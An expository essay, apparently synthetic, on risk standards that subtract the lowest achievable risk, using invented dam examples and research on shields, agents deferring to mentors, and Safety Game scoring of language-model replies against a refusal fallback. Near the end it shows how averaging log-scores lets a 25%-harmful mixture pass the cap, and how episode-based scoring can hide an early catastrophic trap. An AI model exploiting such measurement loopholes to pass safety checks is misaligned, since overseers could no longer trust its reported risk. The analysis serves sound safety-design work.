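# Negligible-risk standards measured against the lowest achievable risk

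## What a risk standard measures and what "lowest achievable" means

A negligible-risk standard is a rule for deciding when a risk is small enough to disregard. The familiar version sets a fixed limit, such as a one-in-a-million probability of disaster, and requires nothing more once the risk is below it. This works badly when no available option can meet the limit. A town below a failing dam may face a real chance of a deadly flood whatever the operators do, and a standard that every option fails doesn't help them choose one. An alternative is to subtract the lowest risk that any available option could achieve from the total risk and consider only the remainder. If the remainder is small, the risk counts as negligible, even when the total is large.

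Criteria of this kind have no single founding text or settled name. Computer scientists who verify automated controllers use one, as do statisticians and cryptographers, and a version appears in the formal theory of moral responsibility. Few of these people were writing safety standards, so their results need some adaptation before they can be used in one.

### Policy, harm event, risk

A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in each situation it may meet. "Release some water" is not yet a policy; "open the spillway halfway whenever the reservoir passes the upper mark, and close it when the inflow drops" is closer. The harm event is the outcome whose probability the standard limits. Risk, written R, is the probability of the harm event under a given policy π:

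R(π) = P(harm event, given that the agent follows π)

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines risk formally in the context of shielding, where a program monitors an automated agent and overrules its more dangerous actions. The paper models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and known probabilities for where each action leads from each state. Some states are bad. A policy may randomise and may depend on the whole history, and its risk is the probability that the system ever enters a bad state.

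R is the probability of one event, so it reflects severity only through how the writer defines that event. Safety-critical industries, by contrast, usually measure harm as severity times likelihood, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). If the harm event is "at least one death", a flood that kills one person counts the same as a flood that kills four hundred. A writer who cares about the difference needs a separate harm event for the larger disaster, with its own limit.

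Statisticians use "risk" differently, to mean the average loss that a prediction rule incurs on new cases. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns in a footnote that this notion is unrelated to safety risk. But in the common case where the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the probability of a wrong prediction, which has the same form as R.

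### The lowest achievable risk

Let Π be the set of policies that count as available. The lowest achievable risk is

V = inf R(π), taken over all π in Π

The infimum is the largest number that no available policy's risk falls below, whether or not any policy achieves it. For a short list of policies, it is the lowest risk on the list.

The distinction matters when the agent has infinitely many options. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, discuss an agent that must pick an action from an infinite list at every step, forever. Every action carries some chance of disaster, but each action's chance is half that of the one before it on the list. By moving down the list as time passes, the agent can keep the risk at step i to at most 1/2^(i+k+1), counting steps from zero. Those risks sum to at most 1/2^k. The agent can choose k as large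 as it likes, so V is 0, but no policy has a risk of 0. Kiefer and colleagues also prove that some policy attains the lowest risk when the agent has finitely many actions at each point and the aim is to stay out of a bad state.

The words "stay out of" matter there. In another of their examples, a person hides behind a bush and wants to run home past an opponent who holds a single snowball. If the harm event is "gets hit", hiding for ever brings the risk to zero and the problem is trivial. If the harm event is "fails to get home unhit", hiding for ever is useless, because the opponent can wait. Running with a small probability q in each round keeps the risk at or below q whatever the opponent does, so V is again 0. But no policy reaches zero, because any positive chance of running gives the opponent a chance to hit. The two versions differ only in how the harm event is worded.

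V also depends on Π, sometimes by a lot. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) contains a small numerical case with four prediction rules, each of which errs with probability exactly 1/2. Each rule is therefore as good as possible among the four, but the best conceivable rule for the same data errs with probability 3/10. The best conceivable rule may also be impossible to use in practice. *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) notes that the classifier with the smallest possible error is one with prior knowledge of the true distribution, which is what a learner is trying to find out.

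### Excess risk and its neighbours

Excess risk is R − V, the part of a policy's risk that a better available policy could have removed. It is never negative. The tolerance, ε, is the largest excess risk that counts as negligible under the standard.

This distinction is standard in statistical learning. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) separates the case where some rule in the class makes no errors (V = 0) from the more realistic case where every rule makes some (V > 0). The goal in the first case is an error rate of at most ε, and in the second it is an error rate within ε of the best rule's. The two goals are the same when V is zero, so a writer who has dealt only with avoidable harms may never have noticed which one they were using.

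*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020) proposes nearly the same formula in ethics. It measures how negligent a choice was by how far its risk exceeded "the minimum possible risk". The paper defines risk differently from R, as the most that a choice could add to the probability of the bad outcome across all the circumstances the agent cannot rule out, and it uses ε for the bad outcome. R matches what the paper earlier defines as the likelihood of the undesired event under a strategy, and V matches the minimum of that likelihood over strategies, both with the unknown circumstances held fixed.

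V is also easy to confuse with standard risk-management terms. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigations, which is the R of whatever policy is in force. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", takes cost into account. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), it requires an operator to keep reducing risk until the costs of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits, and that stopping point may lie well above V. Marginal risk is the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and many frontier AI organisations increasingly rely on it, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Such a baseline is a comparator, a policy or situation that stands in for the true minimum. If the comparator is risky enough, a dangerous policy can show a difference of zero or less.

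### Three tests

With these quantities in hand, a standard can take one of three forms:

| Test | Formula | What the writer must fix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold test | R ≤ τ | the acceptable-risk threshold τ |
| Difference test | R − V ≤ ε | the tolerance ε, and the set of policies behind V |
| Ratio test | R ≤ cV | the multiple c (at least 1), and the set of policies behind V |

The threshold τ is a fixed upper limit that does not depend on V. Regulators routinely use such limits. According to a study cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the UK Health and Safety Commission treated a risk of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The ratio test permits an excess of up to (c − 1)V, so the permitted excess grows with the unavoidable risk and is zero when V is zero.

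No available policy has a risk below V, so a policy can pass the threshold test only if τ ≥ V. Heck and colleagues assume this condition in their framework, "i.e., at least one safe policy exists". In one of their worked examples, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2. If the threshold were 0.05, every policy in that model would fail. A threshold equal to V can be met in their finite models, where a safest policy always exists, but not in the game with the endless list of actions, where V is 0 and no policy can meet a threshold of 0.

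The difference test needs no such condition. As long as ε is above zero, some available policy comes within ε of V, by the definition of the infimum, so at least one policy passes however high V is.

### Two meanings of "negligible"

In ordinary speech, and in most regulation, a negligible quantity is one below some fixed small number. Mathematicians often use the word for a quantity that shrinks towards zero as something else grows, such as the amount of data or the length of a key. The two meanings can differ greatly, and cryptography is a good example because it uses both.

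Ciampi's lecture slides, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, describe a test of an encryption scheme. An attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which. An attacker who guesses at random is right half the time, so no scheme can hold every attacker's success probability below 1/2. Under the fixed-number definition of security, a scheme is secure if every attacker with at most a stated amount of computing time succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + ε. Read as a safety standard, which is not how Ciampi presents it, this definition is the difference test with V = 1/2. The harm event is a correct guess, and a scheme counts as secure even if attackers guess correctly half the time, because that rate is unavoidable.

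The asymptotic definition replaces ε with a function ε(n), where n is a security parameter such as the key length. *A note on negligible functions* (Bellare, 1997) describes this as how theorists formalise a success probability "too small to matter". The function is negligible if, for every power c, it eventually drops below 1/n^c and stays there. For example, an attacker who tries one random n-bit key, and tosses a coin if the key is wrong, succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/2^(n+1), and the excess over 1/2 is negligible.

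An asymptotic guarantee applies only "eventually", so it can hold without bounding the excess at the key size in use. Ciampi compares two negligible functions, n^(−log n) and 2^(−√n). The second is smaller only once n exceeds 65,536, and for shorter keys the first is safer. Ciampi concedes that people care most about the concrete parameters in practice; the asymptotic version mostly makes the theory cleaner.

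A quantity can also go to zero too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense. Hanneke and Xu study a learner that picks whichever rule makes the fewest errors on its n data points. They show that, except for some tiny classes of rules, its expected excess risk falls exponentially fast, somewhat faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly, depending on the class. An exponentially falling excess is negligible in the cryptographic sense, but one that falls like 1/n is not, even though a statistician would be happy with it. In all of these cases the excess shrinks, but the total risk may not. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) points out that the risk of the best decision rule falls as data accumulate but need not vanish, because some uncertainty would remain even if the learner knew every parameter of the model.

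The fixed meaning of "negligible" is the usable one for a standard that somebody has to apply on a particular day, because people such as dam operators have no security parameter they can increase to reduce the risk.

### Three dams

The following example and its numbers are invented. Operators at three dams each choose one policy for the season: full release of the reservoir, partial release, or hold. The harm event is a flood that kills at least one resident this season. Real operators would have rough estimates, not figures to four decimal places. Each cell gives the risk R, with the excess R − V in brackets.

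| Site | V | Full release | Partial release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0040 | 0.0040 (0) | 0.0045 (0.0005) | 0.0200 (0.0160) |
| B | 0 | 0 (0) | 0.0002 (0.0002) | 0.0009 (0.0009) |
| C | 0.3000 | 0.3000 (0) | 0.3005 (0.0005) | 0.3400 (0.0400) |

Full release is the safest option at every site, so its risk is V. With ε = 0.001, the difference test allows at most one extra deadly season in a thousand. Partial release passes at all three sites. Hold passes only at B, where its excess risk of 0.0009 is just below the limit.

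Partial release passes at both A and C because the excess is 0.0005 at each site, although the residents of C face a deadly flood in about three seasons out of ten and those of A in fewer than one in two hundred. Holding the water at A fails the test, even though its risk of 0.02 is about one-fifteenth of the risk from partial release at C. This makes sense to a reader who is thinking about what the operators at C could have done instead, but one who finds it absurd probably wants a threshold test.

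Anyone writing such a standard therefore has to decide whether to subtract the unavoidable risk at all, which policies count as achievable, and whether to compare R with V by difference or by ratio. They must also decide where to use the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities to the circumstances, and how to add up excess risk over a series of decisions. Finally, they must decide whether a fixed threshold also applies and, if so, which test takes precedence when the two disagree.

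## Deciding whether to subtract the unavoidable risk

Suppose a regulator tells the operators at Site C to keep the chance of a deadly flood below one season in a hundred. Even full release, the safest policy, carries a risk of 0.3 per season, so every policy fails. The standard therefore doesn't help the operators choose a policy, even though holding the water would cause four more deadly seasons in every hundred than full release.

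If no policy meets the limit, the regulator could raise the limit until one does, or drop it and order the operators to take the safest policy, but both repairs measure risk relative to V. At Site C, where V is 0.3, a limit of 0.301 gives the same verdicts as the difference test with ε = 0.001, and nobody would choose that limit without knowing V. Ordering the safest policy is the same as applying the difference test with ε = 0, and it would empty the reservoir every year, regardless of how much water the farmers need in July.

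### When no rule is perfect

The same problem arises in machine learning theory. A learner receives examples with known answers, such as documents marked with their topics, and must pick a rule for labelling new documents from a fixed class of rules. In *agnostic* learning, every rule may make errors, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best rule's error rate. According to *Toward efficient agnostic learning* (1992), it is called agnostic because designers give up the belief that nature has a simple explanation.

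Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook, give the definition and credit its formalisation to Haussler. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and for every distribution of the data, a learner with enough examples must return a rule h that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk of h ≤ lowest risk of any rule in the class + ε

The δ allows for an unlucky sample. The rest is the difference test.

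The learner can meet the standard without knowing V. Suppose the class is finite and the sample is large enough that every rule's error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its true risk. The learner picks the rule with the fewest errors on the sample. That rule's true risk is at most ε/2 above its sample error rate, which is no higher than the sample error rate of the rule with true risk V. The latter rate is at most V + ε/2, so the chosen rule's true risk is at most V + ε.

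Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also derive that 2 ln(2N/δ)/ε² examples, rounded up, are enough for a class of N rules. With a thousand rules, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, that is 9,765 examples. The formula doesn't include V, so the same number is enough whether the best rule mislabels 1% of documents or 40%.

### One tolerance for different places

A regulator in charge of all three dams would like that independence too. If she applies a fixed limit of 0.01 everywhere, all three policies pass at Site B, so the limit is loose where safety is easiest to achieve and the operators could bring the risk to zero. Full and partial release pass at Site A, but no policy can pass at Site C, where safety is hardest to achieve. If she instead sets a tolerance of 0.001 on the excess, she needs only one number for the whole river system.

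The regulator still has to estimate V at each site. The learner avoids this by scoring every rule on the same ten thousand examples. Nobody can run a dam through ten thousand seasons, so she will have to take V from a flood model. If the model's V is 0.002 too high and R is correct, the error is twice the tolerance, and a policy that should fail can pass. This drawback of subtracting is greatest at places like Site C, where she is looking for a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers.

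### Harm the agent could not have prevented

Fairness also matters, because a driver may have no way to avoid an accident. If a car is surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy highway and one of them swerves into it, the driver may have no way out. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use this case to show that a self-driving car can't guarantee it will never be in an accident. They call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it at some future time, and the boxed-in car has no such action. A car could avoid ever being boxed in only by staying parked, which raises the separate question of whether not driving counts as an available policy.

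The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model replaces "never be in an accident" with "never be part of the cause of one". It formalises the duty of care from tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. Under its five rules, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others haven't given it. It must also be careful where it can't see far, and avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

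The first of these shows how the model works. On a single lane, the rear car must keep at least this distance d from the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the assumed maximum braking rate of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero. For example, if both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 55 metres.

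Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car which keeps this distance, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too short, will never hit the front car if the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. If every driver keeps to all the rules and assumptions, there are no accidents. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that the model prevents collisions along the direction of travel, but the proof doesn't cover sideways movement.

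If the front car brakes harder than B, the two cars may collide, but under the model the rear car is not at fault. In the example, the rear car could avoid such a crash by staying about 111 metres back, twice the distance the model requires, which would be safe however hard the front car braked. Some crashes for which the rear car is not held at fault are therefore physically avoidable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exclude the larger distance because it would stop the normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set values like B. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

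Responsibility-Sensitive Safety therefore subtracts more than V, if V is the lowest risk that a very cautious car could achieve. The rule about avoiding accidents removes some of this excess. Without it, a car could allow a crash it could easily have avoided, as long as another driver had caused it. A safety standard that adopts "never cause the harm" should also adopt that rule.

The subtraction applies only to other people's mistakes. For errors in the car's own sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep a fixed limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatality per hour of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers.

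### A secret that leaks anyway

In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, the height of a woman named Terry Gross is a sensitive secret. Someone who knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman knows very little about her height. Once a database publishes women's average heights by nationality, that person can work out Gross's height exactly, even if she isn't in the database.

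The general proof extends this trick to any database that gives its users facts they couldn't have predicted. Someone who already knows the database's contents uses some of those facts as a key to encrypt a secret. The encrypted secret is unreadable by itself, but anyone with access to the database can decrypt it. Dwork and Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, explicitly limit the result to useful databases. A database that published only random noise would protect everybody, so the harm is unavoidable only if publishing noise doesn't count as an available policy.

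Dwork's solution was to bound what each person's participation adds. Let K be the randomised procedure that produces the published answers, and let D₁ and D₂ be two databases that differ in at most one person's data. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) is in S]

In this formula, ε is the logarithm of a permitted ratio, not a tolerance on R − V. The baseline is the same database without the person's data. Dwork applies the idea to an insurer who consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross. Suppose ε is 0.1, so that e^ε is about 1.105, and the insurer would refuse her with probability 0.200 without her data. Including her data can raise that probability to at most 0.221.

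Dwork also shows how to achieve this, by adding random noise to each answer in proportion to the largest change one person could make to it. One person can change a count by at most 1, so exponential noise with a scale of 10 gives ε = 0.1. The calculation doesn't depend on what outsiders already know, so the database's owner doesn't have to guess what that is.

The guarantee does not prevent the disclosure of Gross's height. Dwork acknowledges that a bad disclosure can still happen, but the person's own data won't cause it, and she couldn't have prevented it by withholding her data. That is the relevant fact for someone deciding whether to take part in a survey.

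The bound is much less reassuring for a group. If c people take part together, the bound on the ratio becomes e^(cε). With ε = 0.1 and a hundred people, that is a factor of more than 22,000, which is too large to be useful in practice. Dwork accepts this because the database exists to reveal facts about large groups. A safety regulator might not want to, because a hundred factories on one river could each make a negligible difference to the chance of a mass poisoning while together accounting for nearly all of that chance.

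### When the catastrophe may come first

Sometimes the agent also has to learn what is dangerous while the danger is present. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents that learn about an unknown environment by acting in it, and measures them by *regret*, the expected utility of the best policy for that environment minus the expected utility of the agent's own policy. If utility is 1 when the harm event doesn't happen and 0 when it does, regret equals excess risk.

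Subtracting V does not always make a standard passable here. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent has two actions. The first earns a reward every time. The second puts the agent in a state where it never earns anything again, which Kosoy calls a trap. In another environment the two actions are swapped. V is zero in both environments because it is calculated from the best policy for each one, which never enters the trap. But an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't do well in both. If it tosses a coin for its first move, it falls into the trap half the time.

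Kosoy therefore adds an advisor, such as a human expert, to whom the agent can hand over any decision. The advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. The agent keeps a list of the environments it might be in. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might have taken that action in every environment still on the list. Otherwise it delegates. Kosoy proves that the agent's regret shrinks slowly as it plans further ahead. A planning horizon ten thousand times longer reduces the bound on regret by a factor of ten.

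Requiring the advisor to avoid traps doesn't work if a catastrophe is already on its way. Every step of delay then carries some chance of permanent loss, so an advisor who hesitates breaks the condition. Only an advisor who takes the best course at once would meet it, and the agent would hardly need to improve on that advisor. Kosoy's earlier post *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* weakens the condition so that the advisor must avoid traps only in "safe" states, once the threat has been dealt with. In "dangerous" states the advisor may lose long-term value at a limited rate, essentially the rate at which the catastrophe occurs.

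Call that rate λ, the planning horizon H, and the expected time that the best policy needs to end the danger T. In the cases that Kosoy considers most interesting, H is much longer than T, and the agent's regret is at most a constant times

λ × T^(1/4) × H^(3/4)

The assumptions are fairly demanding. The true environment must be on the agent's finite list from the start. The advisor must take the right action with some minimum probability, even in dangerous states, and the agent must be able to observe its rewards unless it has entered a corrupted state.

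In the post's worked example, the agent has to enter the correct binary code of length n to stop the catastrophe, which strikes with probability n⁻⁵ at each step. The best policy enters the correct code in about n steps, so its total risk is about n⁻⁴. The advisor enters digits at random and would need about 2ⁿ steps, by which time the catastrophe has almost certainly happened. The agent's risk is at most a constant times n^(−1/4), so as n grows, the agent becomes nearly certain to succeed where its advisor nearly always fails, which is impressive. But if the constant is 1, a code of ten thousand digits gives a bound of only 0.1, and a bound of 0.001 requires a trillion digits. Nobody could therefore use this bound to check an ε of 0.001 on a particular day.

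The formula also shows that the theorem is less relative than it looks. Because H is longer than T, the bound is always larger than λT, which is roughly the best policy's own chance of catastrophe. The bound can be small only where V is also small. Kosoy's result therefore does not support calling a risk negligible at a place like Site C, where even the best policy often fails.

### Calling a 30% risk negligible

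Partial release at Site C passes the difference test although the residents face a 30.05% chance of a deadly flood this season. Many people would take this as proof that the test is flawed.

The usual reply is that the verdict applies only to the operators' choice. They added a negligible risk, but the risk the residents face is not negligible, and the test never supported the claim that it was. This is a good reply, but it works only under two conditions, and the writer of the standard has to make sure that both hold.

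One is that the operators report V along with the verdict. Partial release has the same excess at Site A as at Site C, so a notice that gives only the excess, or only the word "negligible", would read the same in both towns, although the total risk at C is about 67 times as high. A resident deciding whether to move away needs to know R, and a government deciding whether to rebuild the dam needs to know V. An honest notice at Site C would put the chance of a deadly flood at 30.05%, and explain that 30 percentage points would remain under the safest available policy and partial release adds the other 0.05. It should probably avoid the bare word "negligible", since most readers will apply it to the flood. A writer who wants to use the standard to condemn the state of Site C, as well as the operators' choice, will also need a fixed threshold.

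The other condition is that this was the operators' only decision. Suppose that a year earlier they turned down a repair that would have lowered V at Site C to 0.004, the same as at Site A. It is now too late for the repair, so they subtract a V of 0.3, most of which they caused by refusing it, and partial release passes. But if we treat the two decisions as a single policy and measure from the start of last year, this season's excess is 0.3005 − 0.004 = 0.2965, nearly 300 times the tolerance.

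Kosoy finds the same loophole in a common way of scoring learning agents. Researchers divide the agent's life into episodes and compare its performance in each with the best it could have done from the state its earlier behaviour left it in. An agent that falls into a trap in the first episode can then score perfectly in every later one, because no agent could do better from inside the trap. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to do well in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

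If a previous owner turned down the repair, the new operators can fairly subtract the 0.3, and the previous owner fails the test. This season's risks are the same in both cases, so an assessor who has only those figures can't tell which one applies. The standard therefore has to specify whose decisions are being judged and from what date. It also has to cover future decisions, because the operators will choose again next season and may add another 0.0005 each time.

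## Deciding which policies count as achievable

At Site C, the lowest achievable risk, V, is 0.3, the risk of the safest of the operators' three policies. Suppose they could also evacuate the town for the season, leaving a risk of 0.001 because some residents would refuse to go. V then drops to 0.001. Partial release, which passed with an excess of 0.0005, now has an excess of 0.3005 − 0.001 = 0.2995 and fails. Full release also fails, although the operators handle the water exactly as before.

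A shorter list has the opposite effect. If somebody removes full release at Site A, perhaps because the farmers object to it, V rises from 0.0040 to 0.0045. Partial release still exposes the residents to a risk of 0.0045, but it is now the safest policy on the list, so its excess falls from 0.0005 to zero and it would pass even with ε = 0.

Because V is the lowest risk among the policies counted as achievable, adding a policy can lower V but can't raise it. Any drop in V raises the excess risk of every other policy by the same amount, so their order stays the same when the risks are known. But if the standard ranks policies by their worst-case excess across scenarios, adding a policy can reverse the order of two others.

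Anybody who has to pass the test has a reason to keep the list of achievable policies short. At Site C, leaving out evacuation raises the risk the operators are allowed by 0.299, which is 299 times the tolerance ε. A regulator who bargains hard over ε but lets the operators write the list is therefore negotiating the less important term.

### Doing nothing

If parking counts as an available policy for a self-driving car, V is 0, because a parked car never crashes into anyone. The excess is then the whole risk, so the difference test, a relative standard, becomes a threshold test with the fixed limit τ = ε. The same happens with any list that includes a policy with no risk, such as a database policy of publishing only noise.

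It may be right to count inaction as an achievable policy, since much of the harm from new products comes from things that nobody had to do. If inaction is excluded, a company compares its risky product only with other versions of the same product. Suppose every version has at least a 10% chance of killing someone. The least dangerous version then has zero excess risk, so the company can call its risk negligible even though it could have chosen not to make the product.

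But inaction can be dangerous. Holding the water is the closest thing to doing nothing at the three dams, and it is the most dangerous policy at each. Inaction can also look safe only because the writer defined the harm event narrowly. For example, leaving an ambulance parked looks safe if the writer counts only crashes, but patients who need it may die.

A sensible rule is to count a policy as achievable if the agent could still carry it out at the time of the decision under review. A company deciding whether to deploy self-driving cars can still keep them off the road, so that policy counts as achievable. It doesn't count for a car already boxed in on a highway. A standard for driving manoeuvres can leave out parking, as long as someone has compared the earlier decision to drive with staying parked. Otherwise, no assessment will count the risk of driving at all as excess risk.

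### Costly policies

The operators at Site C will probably object, with some justification, that evacuating a whole town was never realistic. With enough money they could also rebuild the dam or move the town permanently, but a V based on an unlimited budget would make every affordable policy fail, which is the same complaint made about fixed limits.

But if the operators can remove a policy because it is too expensive, they make the decision about cost before the test begins, and nobody else sees it. Their notice would report an excess of 0.0005 for partial release, when the residents bear an extra risk of 0.2995 so that somebody can avoid paying for an evacuation. The operators may be right to save the money, but the residents can't argue with that decision unless they know the extra risk.

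It seems better to include every policy that the agent could physically and lawfully carry out, to state openly when cost is the reason for exceeding ε, and to record any cost-based limits separately. If that is too strict, the assessor can publish two minima. At Site C, V is 0.001 over all policies and 0.3 over the affordable ones, so the spending limit adds 0.299 to the minimum risk.

### Policies that need information the agent lacks

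Suppose a dam's operators must open one of its two gates today. One gate has a hidden crack, and opening it would cause a deadly flood. Opening the other would be harmless. The operators think each gate is equally likely to be the cracked one. The policy "open the sound gate" has a risk of 0. If it counts as achievable, the lowest achievable risk, V, is 0, and operators who toss a coin have an excess risk of 0.5.

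But they can't follow that instruction, because their situation looks the same whichever gate is cracked. If we exclude this impossible policy, V is 0.5 and tossing a coin has no excess risk. V was zero in Kosoy's trap example because that example counted such policies as available.

The case for including informed policies is that they show how much risk ignorance adds. Leaving them out can also reward an agent for staying ignorant, since operators who never look for the crack will pass. The remedy is to include policies that use inspections, tests or requests for expert help, but none that depend on already knowing the answer. If the operators could send down a diver first, and the delay carries a risk of 0.01, then they can follow "inspect, then open the sound gate" today at a risk of 0.01. V falls to 0.01, so tossing a coin has an excess of 0.49 and fails.

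### A mentor in place of the minimum

Even with the list settled, there may be too many policies for anyone to calculate V. An assessor can then use a comparator whose risk, R_C, is easier to observe. The true excess splits into two parts:

R − V = (R − R_C) + (R_C − V)

A comparison with the comparator measures only R − R_C. The rest of the excess over the lowest achievable risk is the comparator's own, and the assessor needs separate evidence that it is small.

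Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a mentor as the comparator. At each of T steps, an agent faces a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what he or she would do. An action's payoff is the chance, between 0 and 1, of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T steps without catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, which equals the agent's risk of catastrophe minus the mentor's.

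The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that these answers carry over to similar situations, which they call *local generalization*. If the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in situation x′, its payoff differs by at most L times the distance between x and x′ from the payoff of the mentor's own action in x.

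This condition isn't enough by itself. Their counterexample divides the range of situations into many small sections, and in each one only one of two actions is safe. The agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another, so it has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. With L = 1, a million steps, ten thousand sections and a thousand questions, at least nine thousand sections get no question, and the agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times. A wrong guess adds only about 1 in 40,000 to the risk on average, but the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to get through. In general, if the agent asks in a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret goes to 1.

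The other condition is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that isn't too complicated. Formally, the class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension, and in the second case the situations must also not be too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of actions a class can reproduce. Ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal, requires the same condition.

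The agent then follows a standard learning algorithm, which gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor. It asks for help occasionally at random, and whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor is not known to have taken in a similar earlier situation. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the rate of asking for help go to zero as T grows.

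If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on regret after T steps shrinks slowly, like T^(−1/(2n+1)) apart from a logarithmic factor. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about two million times as many steps. An assessor with an ε of 0.001 would find the method more useful than the bound.

### When the mentor is unsafe

Low regret relative to a mentor doesn't show that an agent is safe if the mentor is dangerous. Suppose the mentor's risk is 0.2, the agent's is 0.2005, and a better policy has a risk of 0.001. The agent's excess risk is 0.0005 relative to the mentor but 0.1995 relative to the better policy. In an extreme case, where the mentor has only a 0.001 chance of avoiding catastrophe, an agent that is certain to cause one has a regret of just 0.001.

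Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in conference slides with the same title, define regret as a difference of logarithms, which makes that last agent's regret infinite. This definition penalizes an agent that is much worse than a bad mentor, but an agent that copies a bad mentor still has no regret. In their paper, they recommend a mentor who is almost always safe and write that if none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether", which again includes inaction among the achievable policies.

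The paper also scores the mentor on the situations that the agent meets, which leaves open the loophole that Kosoy found in scoring by episodes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, close this loophole in a related model where the agent must also earn rewards. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately, so an early mistake counts against the agent. They prove that, again, the average regret per step and the rate of asking for help go to zero.

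An agent can also have several mentors. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an idealised agent whose actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which believes a large loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls below a fixed level. It also lets a mentor take over at random times, with a probability that falls from 1 in 10 at step 1,000 to 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000.

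Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, measured by reward, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but a vanishing share of steps. For safety, they prove that the agent acting on its own will not trigger any event that a sufficiently short computer program can recognise, unless a mentor has already triggered that event.

This guarantee also depends on the mentors. Adding a mentor can only raise the standard of performance, because the agent has to match the best of them. But the safety result covers only what every mentor avoids, so a single reckless mentor weakens it. Anyone using the result should choose cautious mentors and leave out one who takes risks, even a brilliant one.

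### Fallbacks and existing systems

When an AI system answers questions, the risk of a reply can be measured against the risk of refusing. In *Safety Game*, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026) give a language model a set of possible replies and a safe fallback, usually a refusal. Each reply gets a risk score, and its "extra risk" is that score minus the fallback's. The program picks the most helpful mixture of replies whose expected extra risk stays within a cap.

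The program prompts the model to classify a reply as potentially harmful or not, and takes the log of the probability it assigns to "yes". Like the difference test, this test subtracts one score from another, but because the scores are logarithms, the result is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. A reply with a harm probability of 0.002 therefore has the same extra risk over a fallback at 0.001 as a reply at 0.4 has over a fallback at 0.2, about 0.69 in both cases.

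Averaging the logs can also let a dangerous policy pass. Suppose the fallback scores 0.01, one reply scores 0.5 and another scores 0.0002. The first reply is 50 times as risky as the fallback and the second is 50 times safer, so the logs cancel in an even mixture of the two. The mixture's measured extra risk is zero, which passes under any cap, yet by the same scores it has a 25% chance of producing a harmful reply. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh describe the fallback as having zero risk, which would rule this out. But zero has no finite logarithm, so in practice the fallback gets a positive score, and another reply can score lower. Their method accepts other scoring systems, and a safety standard should average the probabilities themselves.

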